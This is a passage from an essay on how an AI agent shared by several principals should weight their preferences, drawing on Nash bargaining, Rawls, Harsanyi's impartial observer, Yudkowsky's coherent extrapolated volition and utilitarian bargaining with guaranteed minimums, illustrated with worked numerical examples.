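This makes the bargain much fairer, but it gives up part of the argument from consent. Suppose that without a deal, A can get 0.8 by stealing B's research and 0 otherwise. From Gauthier's starting point, the parties should agree on M, which gives A 0.7. A will refuse, because it can get more by stealing. If nobody can stop the theft, the drafters must either offer A at least 0.8 or do without a shared system. They may have good reason to make that offer, as people may have good reason to pay a ransom, but this doesn't show that A deserves the extra weight.

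John Rawls rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes his view that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls called the principle he opposed "to persons according to their threat advantage", and he had in mind advantages such as wealth and political power. If A's alternative is worth 0.5 because A's grandparents happened to buy the land where the data centers now stand, that is no reason for the agent to give A's wishes more weight.

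Rawls was writing about the basic terms on which people live together, and the objection has less force for smaller agreements. Nash's examples include wage negotiations and trade between states, where most people accept that the side with better alternatives gets a better deal. Two companies sharing a scheduling agent are in a similar position, since either can leave when the contract expires and courts will usually protect them from outright threats.

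An extremely powerful AI system shared by two nations is closer to what Rawls had in mind. It could affect nearly everything in the lives of people who took no part in the negotiations, and they couldn't easily leave. The starting weights might also last much longer than the advantages that produced them. A country that was six months ahead when it signed the agreement could keep the larger weight for as long as the system runs.

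## Setting the weights by equal moral standing

A country that is six months ahead in AI has a stronger bargaining position, but its citizens don't matter more than other people. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to set the weights equally. Harsanyi accepted it, although he shared a Nobel Prize for work on game theory. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond in *John C. Harsanyi* (2021), an interview from June 1996, that fairness should depend on power only marginally, if at all, and that people misunderstand Nash's solution when they treat it as a theory of fairness. In his view, a good bargaining model predicts the deal that parties with unequal power will make, and that deal may be unfair.

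### What has to be equal

The moral claim, called *anonymity*, is that the agent should make the same choice if two principals swapped preferences and nothing else changed. Its choice may depend on which preferences people have, but not on who has them.

Only equal weights satisfy anonymity in every case. Suppose the agent gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7. On the 0-to-1 scales, it chooses Z, which is B's favorite. If A and B swap preferences, so that A likes Z best and B likes X best, it chooses X. It sides with B both times, so it violates anonymity. An agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would choose M both times, but it would still side with B if M were unavailable.

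People who agree on this can still disagree about what should be equal. Suppose again that B will lose a livelihood under X and A will only be bored under Z, so B has ten times as much welfare at stake. The table shows the results of three kinds of equality.

| What A and B have equally | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Weight on their 0-to-1 utilities | M (total 1.3, against 1 for X or Z) |
| Weight on their welfare | Z (total 10, against 6.7 for M and 1 for X) |
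| Chance of getting their way | X or Z, by a coin toss |

Equality can also apply to how much influence people have later. Alice and Bob may start with equal weights and end up with very unequal ones because one predicts better. Someone who wants equal final influence will object even if the starting weights were fair.

It also matters whether the equal parties are people or states. Suppose two countries with 90 million and 10 million people share an AI system, and assume, generously, that each government's utility is the average of its citizens' utilities. If each country has a weight of one half, a citizen of the smaller country counts nine times as much as a citizen of the larger one. The moral argument is about people, so it supports weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Weights for companies are harder to set, since companies arguably have no moral standing apart from the people they affect.

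### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first published his argument for equal weights in 1953, in a paper of about two pages. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had remarked that utilities based on gambles have no special use in ethics, and Harsanyi wrote the paper in reply, to show how ethics could use them. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945, but Harsanyi learned of it only later, from Kenneth Arrow.

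Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out the argument with three premises:

- One option is at least as good as another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
- A rational observer's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- If a sympathetic observer had to take A's place, with A's tastes and other traits, the observer would rank A's lotteries as A does.

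Under the third premise, the observer's utility for being A must be A's own utility multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant. We can find both numbers from the observer's utilities for being A in A's best and worst outcomes. Suppose those utilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and the corresponding utilities for being B, who has more at stake, are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Policy | Being A | Being B | Average |
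|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| M | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Because the observer has an even chance of being A or B, the observer's expected utility for a policy is the average in the last column. The observer therefore prefers Z. With *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, so each person's utility has a weight of 1/*n*.

These weights are equal only on the observer's scale. On the 0-to-1 scales, they amount to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, because the observer cares four times as much about the difference between B's best and worst outcomes as about the difference between A's. Another observer who also satisfies all three premises might think that A and B have the same amount at stake, and would then choose M.

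### How the observer compares lives

Harsanyi thought that better knowledge of psychology would bring such observers closer to agreement. In the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), he describes an *extended utility function*, which takes a person's resources and psychological characteristics and returns that person's utility. A and B have different tastes because their genes, education and experiences differ, but the function is the same for everyone. Two observers who knew it would agree on the utility of being A and on the utility of being B.

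Nobody knows this function, so observers have to use their own estimates. Harsanyi points out that people do this all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a concert ticket they can't use. He expected mistakes to be most common when people judge those from other cultures. He also doubted that he could ever tell whether admirers of very obscure abstract art truly enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depended on such cases, but an AI that serves people from every culture may meet many of them.

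A psychological theory could also predict every choice people make without settling how to compare their utilities, because choices don't determine the unit of anyone's utility. The extended utility function therefore has to describe something besides choices, such as how much satisfaction A gets. An observer who thinks satisfaction is the wrong thing to compare could know all the psychology and still disagree with Harsanyi.

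The economist Peter Hammond gets the comparisons from the observer's own preferences instead, by letting the observer choose the probability of becoming each person. The observer in the table finds being A under Z as good as a coin toss between being B under Z and being B under X, since both are worth 0.5. Enough choices like this would reveal how the observer compares A's life with B's, but they would not show that a different observer should agree.

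A better understanding of psychology wouldn't stop people from misrepresenting themselves either. Harsanyi gave d'Aspremont and Hammond the example of people whose preferences depend on which university they attended. Even if an observer knew exactly how university affects preferences, someone could lie about where they studied.

### Why the chances should be equal

Suppose the observer has a 90% chance of being A and a 10% chance of being B. X is then worth 0.640, M 0.634 and Z 0.540, so the observer chooses X. This observer is just as rational and sympathetic as before. The weights are equal in Harsanyi's argument only because the observer's chances are equal, so anyone who doubts that people should count equally can also doubt that the chances should be equal.

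Harsanyi (1955) says that rational impersonal preferences lead to the average of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates". He needs no further postulate only because he has already defined impersonal preferences as those of someone with an equal chance of being anyone, and that definition is itself an ethical choice. Moehler (2018) similarly argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the equal chances express a moral ideal of impersonality, and that we can't decide whether to adopt it from decision theory alone.

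John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to express different ideals, which Moehler lists as autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Rawls's observers don't know who they will be and aren't allowed to assign probabilities to being any particular person, and they choose the option whose worst position is best. In the table, the worst position is worth 0.10 under X, 0.58 under M and 0.50 under Z, so they would choose M. Harsanyi called this an absurd rule for making decisions and thought that giving absolute priority to the worst-off group led to extreme conclusions. Both men treated people impartially, so impartiality alone doesn't lead to a sum with equal weights.

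One can also add equality to the aggregation theorem as an explicit assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Harsanyi stated a version of this principle in 1977. It implies that giving A level 5 and B level 3 is as good as giving A level 3 and B level 5. By Harsanyi's theorem, the value of each outcome is the sum of A's and B's weighted utilities. The two sums are equal only if moving from level 3 to level 5 adds the same amount for A as for B. The same holds for every other pair of levels, so the same gain in well-being counts equally whoever receives it.

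This version is easier to assess because its moral assumption is explicit. It still requires a way to tell when A and B are at the same level.

### Including everyone in an AI's goals

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would give people equal standing and do what humanity would want on reflection, acting where people's considered wishes agree. He argued that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

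Yudkowsky supported this with a thought experiment in which the people you most distrust are about to build such an AI and sincerely want advice on how to avoid a terrible mistake. You can't tell them to put you in charge, because they will delete your name from any advice before reading it. In his example, al-Qaeda programmers advising an atheist American can't expect him to accept "include only Muslims", so they tell him to include everybody. Each side should then follow the advice it would give the other. Deleting the name has the same effect as anonymity, because advice that depends on who you are makes no sense without your name.

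Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that people who share influence have less reason to race and more reason to work together on safety. He added that bitter opponents, such as a member of the Afghan Taliban and a Swedish humanist, could both support the plan, because each could hope that everyone would adopt their view after enough reflection.

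Their agreement would resemble the duel, since each man accepts the plan partly because he expects to win. At least one of them will be disappointed and may then want to leave. The plan needs a better basis, such as the belief that an equal say is fair even to someone who ends up in the minority.

Equal inclusion is also weaker than equal weights. In Yudkowsky's description, the AI would consult everyone but give more weight to wishes that were stronger and more settled. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. He soon came to regard these rules as optional, because they might make it too hard to improve the initial design.

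Equal inclusion also doesn't guarantee that people stay included. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of people, even after reflection, would vote to exclude the other 20%. They might also let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, because only the 20% would mind. He declined to write a bill of rights into the initial design because that would put the programmers' judgment above humanity's. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The programmers could refuse to switch the AI on, and a trusted judge might review the result beforehand, but neither could change the result to suit themselves.

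Harsanyi's sum would protect the minority in some of these cases. If a rule gives 80 people a benefit of 1 each and 20 people a loss of 5 each, the total falls by 20, so the agent rejects it, even though a majority vote would pass it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, specifies that the AI would consult people who exist now, which leaves out future people unless present people decide to include them. Bostrom listed other doubtful cases, including animals, people with severe dementia, and patients whose brain hemispheres have been separated, who might count as one person or two. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees.

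*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* disputes the equal starting point and argues for consulting a selected group rather than everyone. But somebody would have to choose the group, and Yudkowsky's objection to programmers who define wisdom for themselves applies to that choice too. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* raises a more basic problem. CEV assumes that people's values would converge and that some procedure could turn billions of opinions into one, but it doesn't specify the procedure. Even if everyone is included equally, an engineer has to choose a scale for combining wishes that still conflict.

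### Consent, scale and intensity

Powerful parties may refuse equal weights if they can do better alone. Yudkowsky's thought experiment may persuade them that leaving is unfair, but they would still gain by leaving, and he conceded that he didn't know whether even careful, well-meaning projects would find something to fight over. I think this objection shows that equal standing may be hard to achieve, not that it is the wrong standard, just as a slaveholder's refusal to free a slave is no evidence that the slave counts for less.

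A more serious difficulty is that equal weighting depends on a scale. Two parties could each propose a scale that suits them and both claim to want equality. Anonymity rules out some proposals, since the method for setting the scale can't mention anyone's name, wealth or army. But it permits the observer's scale, the 0-to-1 scale and several others, and the parties need a further reason to choose among them.

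People who want their interests to count equally may also worry that a "utility monster", someone with very intense preferences, will dominate the sum. The philosopher Jake Nebel notes that utility monsters require assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as utilities with no upper limit, and a 0-to-1 scale excludes them. But if B may lose a livelihood and A may only be bored, B's interests should dominate, and many people would say that an agent that ignored the difference was not treating B as an equal.

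### When a coin toss seems fairer

Suppose Harsanyi has one concert ticket and two friends who would enjoy it equally. The expected total utility is the same whether he gives the ticket to the first friend, gives it to the second or tosses a coin, so an agent that maximizes the total is indifferent among the three options. Peter Diamond objects that the toss is better because it gives each friend a fair chance.

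The agent could break ties by tossing a coin without reducing total welfare. This doesn't fully answer Diamond, because the agent would stop tossing if one friend would enjoy the concert even 1% more. That friend would then get every ticket, although the other would enjoy them almost as much.

Harsanyi replied with a story about a society that randomly exchanges babies between families. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond that he no longer remembered the argument in detail, but its point seems to be that fair chances are not valuable in themselves. The exchange would give every baby the same chance of growing up rich, yet just as many children would grow up poor. If fair chances were valuable in themselves, we would have a reason to adopt the custom, and hardly anyone thinks we do. But breaking up families does great harm, which might explain our reaction.

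The friends may care how the agent chooses. If going without the ticket is worth 0 to a friend who never had a chance, but 0.1 to a friend who lost a fair toss, the toss has a total of 1.1 and the agent prefers it. The weighted sum can account for this because fairness is part of what the friends want, but it can't account for the view that a toss is better even if neither friend cares about fairness.

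Someone who holds that view can have the agent multiply the friends' expected utilities instead of adding them, as Nash's rule does with gains. The toss then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving the ticket to either friend scores 0. The agent still prefers whatever both friends prefer, but it no longer meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. After the coin lands, it also prefers to toss again, because handing over the ticket scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the agent account for the chance the loser has already had.

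This is a fairly small problem for two owners. They can write a coin toss into their contract for anything they can't divide, and let the agent maximize a weighted sum the rest of the time.

### Letting one person decide

A *random dictatorship* extends the coin toss to everything, so the agent picks a person at random and does what that person wants. If everyone has the same chance of being picked, the rule is anonymous, and it needs no common scale. It also gives people no reason to lie, because a report matters only if the agent picks the person who made it.

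With A and B, however, it leads to X or Z and never to the compromise M, which both prefer to the toss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how much it can cost in larger groups. They consider AI systems that repeatedly choose between two options, and measure welfare by how much better people do than they would if the system chose at random. They prove that whatever each person's chance of being picked, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total. (The only exception is a total that counts just one person.)

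Random dictatorship does worst when a few people care a great deal and most others weakly want the opposite. Suppose one option saves one person's job, worth 1,000 to that person, and the other gives 99 people slightly faster service, worth 1 to each. Compared with the average result of a coin toss between the options, saving the job raises the total by 450.5, and faster service lowers it by the same amount. A random dictatorship has a 99% chance of choosing faster service, so its average total is about 441 lower than that of the coin toss, which ignores everyone's wishes.

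Equal weights on 0-to-1 utilities would do slightly worse. With only two options, they amount to a majority vote, so the person would always lose the job. Equal weights on welfare would save the job, but only if the agent could find out that it was worth 1,000 to the person, who would have a reason to exaggerate.

Real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food deliveries, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whom a vehicle will hit. In all four, it lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what was better and differed in how much they cared, so it mattered less whom the system picked.

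Chatbot developers may already be using something close to a random dictatorship. In the usual training method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model on all their judgments without tracking who made which. Under certain assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone as a system that picks one rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. Someone who supplies twice as many judgments therefore has twice the influence. A company that recruits most of its raters in one country has chosen unequal weights, perhaps without noticing.

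Even equal weights can leave some people badly off. In the chatbot data, each of three systems left some of the 2,387 people worse off than random answers would have: one that maximized total welfare, one trained in the usual way, and a random dictatorship. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum could prevent this, but doing so in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

### Equal at the start or equal throughout

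Even if Alice and Bob choose equal starting weights on a scale they both accept, a single red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. In the daily cakes example, Bob typically has almost no weight left after 100 cakes.

The rule that gave Alice the larger weight is anonymous. If she and Bob had swapped both their tastes and their beliefs, Bob would now have the larger weight. The robot also gave both of them the same terms. Each preferred the bet to splitting the cake, and Bob would have had the whole cake if it had been green. On this view Bob has no complaint, just as someone who loses a fair bet must still pay. If the robot restored equal weights whenever Bob lost, it would give him a better deal than the one Alice accepted.

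One weakness in this defense is that Bob didn't choose his prior the way people choose how much to bet. He may lose influence because of where he grew up. Harsanyi might have had some sympathy for Alice. He objected to Rawls's view that people deserve no credit for talents they owe to luck, and thought that those who develop their talents and use them for everyone's benefit deserve some. But we can give a good forecaster credit, or money, without giving her wishes more weight.

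Suppose Harsanyi's observer is considering the bet, has an even chance of being Alice or Bob, and thinks the chance of red is *q*. Under the bet, being Alice is worth 30*q* and being Bob is worth 30(1 − *q*), so the bet is worth 15 on average whatever *q* is. Splitting the cake is worth 20, so the observer refuses the bet. But if the observer would also take on the beliefs of whichever person they become, the bet is worth 27 in either place, and the observer accepts it.

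The answer therefore depends on whether a sympathetic observer should adopt people's beliefs as well as their tastes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's wording, "tastes and other traits", allows both readings. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. If that argument is right, equal standing requires the robot always to give weight to Bob's wishes, but not to give his forecasts any special weight.

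This supports the view that people can't stake their moral standing, even voluntarily. Many countries let citizens gamble away their savings but not sell their votes, and a citizen who is wrong about every election can still vote in the next one. Yudkowsky similarly strongly disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He asked why an AI that could work out what the best people would want after further reflection should not do the same for everyone.

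Yudkowsky's proposal also treats mistaken beliefs differently from Critch's rule. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky's AI would conclude that Fred really wants box B. Critch's rule would reduce Fred's weight once the agent saw the diamond in box B. Under Yudkowsky's approach, Fred isn't penalized for his error, but he must trust the AI to know better than he does.

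Owners who want equal influence throughout can use Gilboa and colleagues' approach and let evidence change only the weights on their beliefs. But both owners then give up a bet they would have liked, and they may decide not to share a robot at all.

I would let Alice and Bob make the bet, since they can limit it to cake and both can find another dessert. A similar bet is harder to justify for an AI that affects most of what people care about, especially when governments agree to it on their behalf. A citizen whose government made bad forecasts could lose nearly all influence over that AI without having made any forecast, and would have a strong claim to get that influence back.

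## Combining equal weights with terms each party will accept

Equal moral standing is a good reason for equal weights, but a principal that could do better alone may refuse them. One compromise is to keep the weights equal and guarantee each principal at least its disagreement utility, which is what it could get alone. The principals agree on a common utility scale, and the agent maximizes the unweighted sum of their utilities over the policies that meet every guarantee.

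*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economists don't usually count maximizing the sum without such limits as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal.

### When a limit changes the weights

Suppose A and B again choose among X, M and Z, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1) to them, and keep their 0-to-1 scales. If A could get 0.5 alone and B 0.1, M gives each party more than that and has the highest total, so A's stronger position doesn't affect the choice. If A could get 0.8 alone, M gives A too little. The agent then chooses a lottery with a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of M, which gives A exactly 0.8 and B 0.4.

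The table compares this mixed rule with Nash's. Each cell gives A's utility and then B's. In every row, B can get 0.1 on its own.

| What A can get alone | Equal weights with limits | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.725, 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.825, 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.875, 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.925, 0.15 |

The effect on the weights follows from standard optimization theory, though this derivation does not come from a published account of the rule. Suppose the agent's chosen policy leaves everyone strictly above their limits. If another policy had a higher total, the agent could switch to it with a small enough probability to raise the total while keeping everyone above their limits. So no such policy exists, and the chosen policy is also optimal under equal weights alone.

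Suppose A's utility is exactly at A's limit of 0.8. If we lower that limit by 0.01, the agent can move to (0.79, 0.42), which raises total utility by 0.01. The limit therefore reduces total utility by one unit for each unit it guarantees A. Adding this one to A's original weight of one gives A an effective weight of two, twice B's. X and M tie at that ratio, as before.

The contract therefore has to state the limit as well as the weights. The limit solves the problem Critch raised about such ties, because it determines a single point on the straight stretch of the frontier.

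### What A's alternative entitles A to

When A can get 0.8 alone, the mixed rule gives A no gain from sharing and gives B a gain of 0.3. Nash's rule gives A a gain of 0.075 and B a gain of 0.15. Both rules give A at least 0.8, because A would leave if it got less. Nash's rule also gives A a share of what the two produce together because A has that alternative.

Someone who thinks A owes its strong position to luck will see no reason to give A more than the minimum it would accept. If A's alternative reflects years of work that the shared agent will draw on, it seems unfair for B to take the whole gain. The mixed rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

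The mixed rule is attractive mainly because it protects the weaker party from the extremes of bargaining. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers an AI that bargains with humans over how to divide what they produce. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, Nash's solution approaches the best share for the AI that humans would still accept. If A had that much power and could get 0.5 alone, A would end up with almost 0.95 and B with little more than 0.1, whereas the mixed rule would still choose M.

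But a party that gains nothing has no positive reason to sign. The owners could add a small margin to each limit. Raising A from 0.8 to 0.82 would lower B from 0.4 to 0.36, and B may accept that loss as fair if it gets A to sign.

### Published versions

Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls the mixed rule the "classic utilitarian" bargaining solution. Pivato imagines a society that must choose one rule for a long random series of future bargains, in which each person is equally likely to take each role. Members who want the highest expected utility would choose the classic utilitarian solution over any other.

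Pivato raises the familiar objection that the rule needs a common scale, so he defends a relative version, which sets each person's disagreement utility to 0 and their best result from any acceptable deal to 1. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives the same version from conditions on how a rational arbitrator should treat lotteries. Peitler also derives the version without rescaling, for cases where the units already mean something, such as willingness to pay.

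Rescaling utilities from the disagreement point lets bargaining power affect the weights again. Suppose the agent has another policy, V, worth 0.85 to A and 0.42 to B. On the original scales, M still has the higher total, 1.3 against 1.27. But if A can get 0.5 alone and B can get 0.1, acceptable deals cover a range of about 0.46 for A and 0.61 for B. Rescaling these ranges to the same length makes a unit of A's utility count about 1.32 times as much as a unit of B's, so the agent switches to V. A gets extra weight because of its alternative, even though it would have accepted M. Owners who want equal weights should therefore set the scale before they look at anyone's alternatives.

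Peitler's best argument for adding utilities is that it avoids waste. Suppose two people want an item that only one can have, and the only available coin toss has a 90% chance of destroying it. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both select the toss, because it gives each person a 5% chance instead of leaving one with nothing. A rule that adds utilities would give the item to one of them. But requiring terms that each person will accept can bring the waste back. If each could get a utility of even 0.01 without an agreement, only the toss would give both at least that much.

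Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, argue that a rational party should refuse anything worse than what it could get alone, and also anything below the least it would get from any Pareto-optimal agreement. This changes Nash's solution, which measures gains from the reference point. It wouldn't change the mixed rule, because every Pareto-optimal policy already meets the extra requirement.

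### Limits that change after signing

Suppose A's alternative is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8, and B's is worth 0.1. If they sign before they find out which, A's expected alternative is 0.5 and they agree on M. If they wait, they choose M when A's alternative is worth 0.2 and (0.8, 0.4) when it is worth 0.8, which gives A an average of 0.75 and B an average of 0.5. Waiting raises A's average by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.1.

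Pivato credits the economist Roger Myerson with proving that the classic utilitarian solution is the only one for which such timing doesn't matter. As the example shows, the timing can be irrelevant only while no limit binds.

Signing early works only if A can't leave later. Economists who study couples make the same distinction. In the model in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026), each partner's weight stays constant if both are fully committed. If commitment is limited, the weights change with news about wages and wealth, and past weights influence later ones. A household robot whose owners can separate might need weights that change in this way.

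The agent can plan so that participants remain willing to stay at every stage. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) studies policies that meet this requirement. For each situation, its method computes the most one side can get for every level of utility promised to the other. Requiring willingness at every stage would rule out the lottery between X and M when A can get 0.8 alone, unless the result binds the parties. A would do better by leaving if the draw selects M, and B would do better by leaving if it selects X.

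### Limiting what a bad forecast can cost

Critch's rule can take away nearly all of a principal's weight after signing, so owners who think equal standing should not be gambled may want to limit how far the weights shift. They could cap the ratio of the current weights or guarantee the loser a minimum utility. The calculations below apply these two ideas, which Critch's paper does not consider, to his cake example.

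With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. The robot gives someone the whole cake whenever their weight is more than twice the other's. Any cap below 2 to 1 therefore makes it split every cake, so when they sign, each owner expects 20 instead of 27. A cap between 2 to 1 and 9 to 1 has no effect.

A guaranteed minimum is easier to adjust. Suppose the contract guarantees the loser an expected utility of 6 once the color is known. If the cake is red, the robot splits it with 30% probability and otherwise gives it all to Alice, so Alice expects 27 and Bob expects 6. Before they know the color, each owner expects 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 6 = 24.9, which is 2.1 less than without the guarantee. Raising the guarantee by one unit lowers this expectation by 0.35, up to a guarantee of 20, when the robot always splits the cake.

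A cap on weights also doesn't guarantee anyone a particular result. Under a cap of 3 to 1, an agent choosing among X, M and Z may give A three times B's weight. It then chooses X, and B gets nothing. The effect of the cap also changes if someone changes the units in which their utility is measured.

The minimum has to be something both owners can check, such as one slice of every cake. If the contract promises Bob a certain expected utility calculated from his own beliefs, the robot may meet its terms while giving him almost nothing, because he wrongly expects his luck to improve.

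Capping the running ratio does help the robot respond to change. In the daily cakes example, Bob typically needed about 94 cakes to catch up after the chance of red fell to 50%. With a cap of 9 to 1, he needs about 25.

Blume and colleagues make a similar comparison for financial markets. A borrowing limit caps how much a trader with wrong beliefs can lose, while a tax on trades only slows the losses. In one of their simulations, the true chance of an event is 50% and two traders' estimates lie anywhere from 45% to 55%. With unrestricted betting, the worst result for either trader is as bad as permanently losing about 6.5% of consumption. If they can only save and borrow, within a limit, the figure is about 0.5%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that preventing bets can protect people with fairly little loss, even when it also prevents some useful insurance.

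### Exaggerated alternatives

The earlier table also shows what A can gain by lying about how much it can get alone. Suppose the true figure is 0.5. Under Nash's rule, every exaggeration that B believes helps A, and claiming 0.7 raises A's utility from 0.725 to 0.825. Under the mixed rule, A gains nothing from any claim up to 0.7. Above that, A gets whatever it claims, up to 0.95, and B loses twice as much as A gains.

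Peitler designed a procedure that detects inflated claims about how good a deal is. Each party proposes a policy and states a probability for every party. If the proposals differ, the one whose probabilities have the higher total usually goes to a vote, in which each party can accept the policy or take a gamble. In the gamble, the party gets to choose any policy it likes with the probability the proposal states for it, and otherwise there is no deal. If a proposal for policy M states 0.9 for A when M is really worth 0.7 to A, A will prefer the gamble and reject M. The arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's utilities, but the parties must know each other's, so the procedure may suit a couple better than two rival governments.

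Parties that can pay each other have another option. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies bargaining in which each party knows only its own alternative to an agreement. When a buyer's budget is large enough compared with the seller's, an efficient procedure acceptable to both always leads to a trade at a fixed payment. Neither party can gain by exaggerating its alternative, because the payment doesn't depend on what either says about it.

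### Threats

A threat to hurt the other side is much less useful under the mixed rule. If A threatens to flood B's study, B's limit falls, but M already satisfied the old limit, so the agent still chooses M. Preparing for conflict, which helped under Nash's rule, is also much less useful. When A can get 0.5 alone and B can get 0.1, either party would give up 0.02 to prepare and gain nothing from it.

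Threats still work against a party whose limit binds. Suppose B can get 0.8 alone and A can get nothing alone, so the agent gives A 0.35 and B 0.8. If A can credibly threaten to reduce B's alternative to 0.6 or less, the agent returns to M and A gets 0.7. A threat between two parties can therefore cancel the advantage of a good alternative, but it can't push the victim below what equal weights would give.

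A party can still gain by improving its own alternative, even dishonestly. If A can get 0.8 by stealing B's research, the mixed rule gives A 0.8. Two nations would still have a reason to race before they sign, because a nation whose alternative is worth more than M gets better terms.

### Those who cannot refuse

The agent can include someone in the sum without giving them a veto. Suppose the neighbor C, who gets 1 from X or Z and 0 from M, counts equally with A and B. X and Z now total 2 each, and M totals 1.3. If A can get 0.5 alone and B 0.1, the agent chooses a lottery between X and Z that gives X a 50% to 90% chance. With a 70% chance of X, A expects 0.7 and B 0.3, so both do better than they would alone.

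But A and B could do better still by building an agent that ignores C and chooses M, since B would gain 0.3 and A would lose nothing. The individual limits don't prevent this, because they compare the deal only with what each party could do separately. C is safe only if A and B care about C or if someone else insists that C be included. For example, a regulator could refuse to license a shared agent that leaves C out, which would make separate robots the only alternative to the lottery.

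If the sum includes many outsiders, such as every animal or future person the agent might affect, their interests could outweigh the owners' on almost everything. The owners would then get only the minimum they will accept and have no reason to share an agent, so they would need a larger margin above that minimum.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests a different way to include people who are absent from the talks. A language model simulates the agreement that everyone with a stake would reach if they were rational, well informed and had unlimited time. The simulation includes C, but what C would consent to still depends on what happens without a deal. Someone whose life would be terrible without a deal might accept very little, while an equal weight in the sum would count their interests fully however weak their bargaining position was.
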